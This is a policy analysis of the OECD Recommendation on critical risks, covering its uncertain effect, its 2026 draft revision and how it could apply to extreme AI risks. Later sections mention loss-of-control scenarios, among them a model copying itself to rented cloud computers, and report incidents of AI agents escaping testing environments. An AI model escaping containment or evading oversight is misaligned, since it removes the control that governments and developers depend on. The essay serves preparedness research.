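Nearly all the governments surveyed said that the Recommendation had inspired their national strategies in some way. Documents support this in a few cases. Germany cites the Recommendation in its 2022 disaster resilience strategy, and Ireland cites OECD guidance several times in its 2021 guideline on critical infrastructure. France and the United Kingdom reported drawing on the Recommendation for their national resilience plans. Other countries, including Colombia, Kazakhstan, Luxembourg and Morocco, used it to assess policies, review laws or reorganise institutions.

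A citation shows that officials read the Recommendation and found it useful, but they may have wanted to do the same thing anyway. It is also weak evidence about the rest of a country's system. The OECD found in its later study of emerging risks that Ireland still has no dedicated institution for identifying risks systematically.

Other causes could explain much of the progress. The European Union's rules on national risk assessments are older than the Recommendation, and EU members need an assessment to qualify for regional funds. The OECD lists that funding condition among the policies to which the Recommendation contributed. Even if the Recommendation did contribute, a finance ministry is more likely to respond to the prospect of losing money than to a non-binding text. COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine gave governments further reasons to act.

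There is also no good comparison group, because every OECD member has adhered and countries outside the OECD differ from its members in too many other ways. Death rates do not show whether the Recommendation has had an effect. The OECD reports that average deaths from disasters in Adherents have fallen in recent decades, and credits investment in protection, but that trend covers many years before 2014 and the figures exclude heatwaves and COVID-19.

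Governments' ratings of their own work are weak evidence of the Recommendation's effect. In 2016, slightly under half of respondents said they had fully implemented the principle on crisis management, and the rest said they had partially implemented it. Four years later, most of them had to set up new structures to coordinate their response to the pandemic. The OECD, which wrote and promotes the Recommendation, also designed the surveys and interpreted the answers. The Recommendation seems to have given officials a shared vocabulary and a useful checklist, but its effect on how well countries withstand disasters remains unknown.

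### The draft revision

The OECD had begun updating the Recommendation by June 2025, when it included the Recommendation in a list of forthcoming instruments prepared for ministers (OECD, 2025). According to the second review, an update was needed because the pandemic had exposed the limits of preparedness plans and the fragility of some supply chains, and because the 2014 text offered too little specific guidance on emerging risks and on turning lessons into policy. The OECD also proposed covering the risks of new technologies and their use in making government more efficient and accountable.

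The public consultation ran from 13 January to 14 February 2026 and was open to anyone, including companies and researchers. In its summary of the draft, the OECD added extreme weather, hybrid threats and the growing role of digital technology to the reasons for revising the text. Hybrid threats combine military means with others, such as sabotage and disinformation.

The draft keeps most of the 2014 approach but arranges it around five elements of a national system:

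- a comprehensive approach that covers all hazards and involves the whole of society
- a process for assessing critical risks and using the results to close gaps in capabilities
- disaster risk reduction, continuity of critical infrastructure and security of supply for essential goods
- the capacity to adapt to unanticipated national crises
- transparency, accountability and continuous learning

The second element ties the assessment to the gaps a government has to fill, which responds directly to the failure that COVID-19 exposed. The draft also gives security of supply much more prominence, making secure supplies of essential goods an aim in itself. The 2014 text mentions supply chains mainly as something for governments and companies to share information about.

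The change on accountability could be the most contentious. The OECD says the revised text would "continue" to recommend holding officials accountable "for failure to carry out responsibilities", but the 2014 version contains no such provision. It recommends accountability in general terms, along with incentives to analyse risks and ways to monitor implementation. Since most governments surveyed have no body to hold officials accountable, many would have to create one or give new powers to an existing institution.

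Even if the Recommendation were clearer, national governments would still face the hardest decision, which is whether to pay for supplies such as masks that may expire unused. The OECD Council can recommend that they use risk assessments to close gaps, but it cannot make their finance ministries fund the supplies.

The Public Governance Committee must approve the final draft before the Council can adopt it. The text was still in draft when the consultation closed on 14 February 2026. There is no later dated evidence of its progress, and it is not known to have been adopted.

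## Whether the Recommendation fits extreme risks from advanced AI

The 2014 text does not mention AI, but the OECD has connected the Recommendation to AI in later work. In its 2026 review, the OECD named AI among the risks that governments need to understand better, along with hybrid threats, supply chain disruption and emerging climate risks. In the review's opening chapter, it gave AI as an example of a new technology whose risks governments may struggle to manage while competing over it. Polchar and Alfonzo Santamaria included the misuse of AI in their paper on emerging critical risks.

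In *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, the OECD presents two AI bodies as examples of good practice. One is its own Expert Group on AI Futures, which began work in July 2023. The group reviewed about 250 sources and listed 36 potential risks from AI. Members rated each risk by its importance and by how much could be done about it, then narrowed the list to ten priorities through discussion. These include sophisticated cyberattacks, developers racing each other at the expense of safety, AI systems whose objectives do not match human values, and disasters in critical systems, as well as privacy infringement and inequality. The group did not rate likelihood, so its list cannot serve as a ranking of critical risks.

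The second example is the UK's Central AI Risk Function, which the science department set up in autumn 2023. It keeps a register of AI risks to national security, the economy and society. The OECD took its description of the unit from a minister's written answer to Parliament, which explains the unit's purpose but is not evidence of how well it works.

The OECD (2023) held a closed workshop on future AI risks under an initiative on "Emerging Global Existential Risks", partly to inform its work on emerging critical risks.

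Researchers have written a good deal about preparing for AI emergencies, but they seldom seem to use the Recommendation. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) does not list it among its references. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) cites two other OECD works on risk and resilience, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites no OECD work. The summary of *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), a study for the UN disaster-risk office (UNDRR), places AI within the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risk. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction of how someone could apply the Recommendation to extreme AI risks, and it is not attributable to any particular author.

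### The argument and its premises

1. Adherents have undertaken to assess and prepare for critical risks.
2. Some severe risks from advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, meet the definition of a critical risk.
3. Adherents have therefore undertaken to assess and prepare for those AI risks.

The first premise is true only in a weak sense, because the commitment is only political and each government decides which risks are critical. A government that left AI out would not break any rule, although officials from other countries might question the omission in a peer review.

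The second premise has two parts, because the definition combines likelihood with the national significance of the consequences. The consequences are easier to establish. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of events in which people lose control of an AI system. The mildest covers events too small or brief to reach the economic threshold that United States agencies use for national-level events, so the two worse degrees start roughly where national significance does. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, in line with China's disaster relief plan and a Californian law on AI. Harm on that scale is more than enough by the OECD's own standards, since its table of nationally significant events includes a tornado that killed nobody.

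Some governments already group AI with older dangers. US law required an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, and the one RAND (2024) produced covers AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases. China is not an Adherent, so a government can evidently reach this view without the Recommendation. The United States is an Adherent, but Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) noted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that its National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI.

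Whether the Recommendation fits depends largely on the AI risk. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen, or criminals used it to attack a power grid, the result would be a familiar kind of disaster with a new contributing cause. Many countries already treat such disasters as critical, and the OECD's definition of an emerging critical risk covers familiar dangers under new conditions. Loss of control over AI is harder to fit because no disaster of that kind has happened.

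Slow damage is also hard to classify. The *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes two routes to an existential catastrophe. In one, a very powerful system causes a sudden disaster. In the other, smaller disruptions pile up until society can no longer cope. The Recommendation covers gradual-onset risks, so it does not exclude the slow route. But a national risk assessment usually needs a scenario with a beginning and measurable damage, and a long series of small failures does not provide one.

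### When nobody can estimate the likelihood

The other half of the definition is the main difficulty. According to the ITU, some experts consider severe outcomes such as loss of control implausible, while others rank them with pandemics and nuclear war. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) gives three reasons why more study may not settle the matter soon: there is little historical evidence, the systems change quickly, and their behaviour in tests does not always predict their behaviour in use. For example, researchers may know that a system can help with certain hacking tasks but not how many more attacks will follow. The post appeared on the OECD's AI site on 4 December 2026, but it gives its authors' views, not the OECD's.

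A simple calculation shows the problem this causes for a ranking. All the figures here are invented:

| Danger | Chance in any year | Damage | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 1 in 20 | $2 billion | $100 million |
| AI disaster, low estimate | 1 in 10,000 | $500 billion | $50 million |
| AI disaster, high estimate | 1 in 100 | $500 billion | $5 billion |

On the low estimate of 1 in 10,000, the AI disaster matters half as much as the flood, and on the high estimate of 1 in 100 it matters fifty times as much. The two matter equally at a chance of 1 in 5,000, so an expert who cannot choose between the estimates cannot tell which disaster matters more. A government could instead rank risks by their worst possible outcome, which would put the AI disaster first on either estimate, but it would then have to rank asteroids the same way.

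Mengesha and colleagues argue that national risk registers handle this kind of danger badly. They report that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000. The works they cite with these figures date from 2018 and 2021, so the current rules may differ. If the figures are right, the time limit is probably the bigger obstacle, because many of the systems people worry about do not exist yet. The hypothetical AI disaster would meet the likelihood threshold, since even the low estimate is ten times the minimum.

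Mengesha and colleagues also say that the UK classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than an acute risk that could start an emergency. AI may be both. The classification matters because emergency planners have no event to plan for when a risk is chronic.

### Preparing without a forecast

The Recommendation partly avoids the problem because its provisions on plausibility, core capabilities and unforeseen crises do not require a probability estimate. Wasil and colleagues take the same approach to AI emergencies. They describe plausible scenarios, such as a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and ask whether the federal government could detect and respond to each one.

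Mengesha and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to plan for AI in this way. They start from four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI and cyberattacks using AI. For each class they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether the AI acts without human approval. These give eight combinations per class, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each, preferring the more severe where several fit. The method is meant to produce variety, so that planners do not prepare only for whichever disaster is in the news. The resulting library has 28 scenarios.

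They then define a capability as an action a government can take on a particular target, such as containing a model already in use. For each scenario, raters decide whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects on a three-point scale. Governments can apply different rules to the same ratings when choosing capabilities. A cautious government might pick those that help in many scenarios and do little harm, while another might fund those that matter only in the worst cases.

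In the pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If that result holds, governments could start with these two abilities without first agreeing on how likely an AI disaster is. The researchers judged that all but one of the capabilities they rated would generally need preparation. Existing institutions could partly handle the biological and cyber scenarios but were much weaker on loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of those 12 could make the whole response fail.

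These results are very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of using an outside panel. The researchers say they treat the ranking as tentative. They also preferred scenarios with a clear trigger, so their scenarios cover less of the slow accumulation of harm that the ITU describes. The method is more convincing than the findings, partly because governments already use it for other dangers. The UK's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, for example, covered 23 response capabilities.

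The invented figures show when this kind of planning works. Suppose a secure emergency communications network would cost $12 million a year and cut the damage from either disaster by a tenth. It would save an expected $10 million a year on floods, which is less than it costs. On the low estimate, it would also save an expected $5 million a year on the AI disaster, bringing the total to $15 million, so the government should build the network whichever estimate is right.

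If the same money instead bought a system for shutting down rented computing power, which would be useless in a flood, it would save $5 million a year on the low estimate and $500 million on the high one, so the decision would again depend on the likelihood. This limits the reply considerably. When Mengesha and colleagues looked for capabilities that only existential scenarios required, they found a single group, which covers containing computing power, models, their deployment and the infrastructure they run on. A general case for preparedness therefore gives the least support to the preparations most specific to extreme AI risk.

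The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion. Governments that adhere to the Recommendation have good reason to study plausible AI disasters and to build capabilities that would help in many of them, but they could do all they promised about unforeseen crises without making any plan specific to AI. Most have not even developed the shared capabilities that ordinary disasters require.

### Disasters that leave nobody to recover

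Resilience includes the ability to recover, and a society cannot recover from extinction. UNDRR's *Hazards with escalation potential* notes more broadly that the worst hazards can affect many systems at once and bypass established ways of responding and coping. Several parts of the Recommendation would then be of little use, since insurers might be unable to pay and the government might no longer exist to learn from the disaster.

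This is a serious objection to relying on resilience alone, but emergency planning is still useful. Many severe AI disasters would be survivable, and even an extinction-level crisis might have an early stage when people could still stop it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. A government can decide in advance who would detect this, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would use to shut the computers down, though it is unknown whether there would be enough time to act.

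Measuring a country's resilience to such an event is also difficult. Gandhi and colleagues proposed indicators of how vulnerable a society is to AI-related harm, how well it could respond and how well it could adapt over time. They tried these on Australia for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and found room for improvement in areas including medical stockpiles and the cybersecurity workforce. They considered adding loss of control but left it out because the definitions were not developed enough. Resilience planning is thus most developed for dangers that health and cybersecurity agencies already know.

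### Stopping the hazard at its source

Most of the preventive measures in Part IV aim to reduce exposure and vulnerability. Governments build dykes and keep houses off flood plains, for example, because they cannot stop the rain. AI is different because companies create the hazard, and a government could in principle stop them. The Recommendation's provisions on human threats such as terrorism focus on detecting people who mean harm, but an AI developer may cause a disaster while trying to make a useful product.

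The provisions on keeping critical infrastructure running also fit awkwardly, because in an AI emergency the safest course might be to switch off an AI system. If hospitals and banks depended on that system, a government would have to weigh the danger of leaving it on against the damage from stopping it. Continuity plans would help, since the system would be easier to shut down if hospitals could manage without it.

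Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with fire safety, saying they are more interested in building codes that stop fires from starting than in fire escapes. They propose that China require frontier safety policies, in which a developer tests its models for certain dangerous capabilities at set intervals and commits in advance to particular safeguards if the models reach them. They concede that such policies work best for risks that people can anticipate and measure, and depend on good tests and on companies keeping their word.

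A related objection is that the Recommendation addresses governments, while the people with the most control over advanced AI work in companies. Under Part II, governments can invite businesses to take more responsibility, but an invitation would not stop a company racing its rivals. Régis and colleagues mention recent incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. These incidents suggest that the first signs of trouble may well appear inside a developer.

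Even so, there is a lot that only governments can do. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a developer's safety thresholds trigger action only by that developer. The state still has to check whether a company has crossed a threshold, compel it to act if necessary and deal with the consequences. The incident reports that new laws require are also of little use unless a government agency can understand them and respond. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Zhang and colleagues.

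The Recommendation is most useful for that part of the problem. Its provisions on early warning, a clear lead authority and regular exercises would apply to an AI emergency without much change. Wasil and colleagues recommend ways a government could get the warning in time, including regular interviews with developers' staff, auditors inside the companies and a hotline staffed by specialists. In their loss-of-control scenario, worried employees have information the government needs but do not know whom to contact.

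### Resilience and the OECD's AI principles

Apart from the weakness of forecasts, another reason to invest in resilience is that developers may become harder to control and international rules may not fill the gap. Gandhi and colleagues cite an argument that restricting what AI systems can do will become less effective as training costs fall and more people can build powerful systems without safeguards. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that the political economy of AI makes global coordination nearly impossible, and concludes that states and companies must prepare for an AI-driven crisis and its aftermath.

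Resilience can also mean more than emergency response. Régis and colleagues describe a guide for policymakers, developed by three researchers with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila. The guide recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and staying able to adapt as knowledge improves. If AI's effects arrive gradually, institutions may have time to do this, and the Recommendation's slow cycle of assessment, exercises and review would suit the problem fairly well. But if AI causes a disaster before institutions have changed much, prevention by developers would matter far more.

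The OECD has a separate instrument for that work. Its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in 2019, addresses governments and the organisations that develop and operate AI, and calls for systems to be robust, secure and safe. The OECD's AI site also hosts a reporting framework through which developers of advanced AI can share how they reduce risks. The Recommendation on critical risks covers a country's preparations for harm that such prevention at the source fails to stop.

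Neither instrument is binding, so the power to halt a dangerous project has to come from national law. Each government also needs someone to connect its technology ministry with its emergency planners, because the ministry may know about a risk that the planners have never rehearsed. In the UK, the science department has an AI risk register and the Cabinet Office leads a national assessment of response capabilities. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, no body is responsible for working out what capabilities the whole government would need in an AI emergency.
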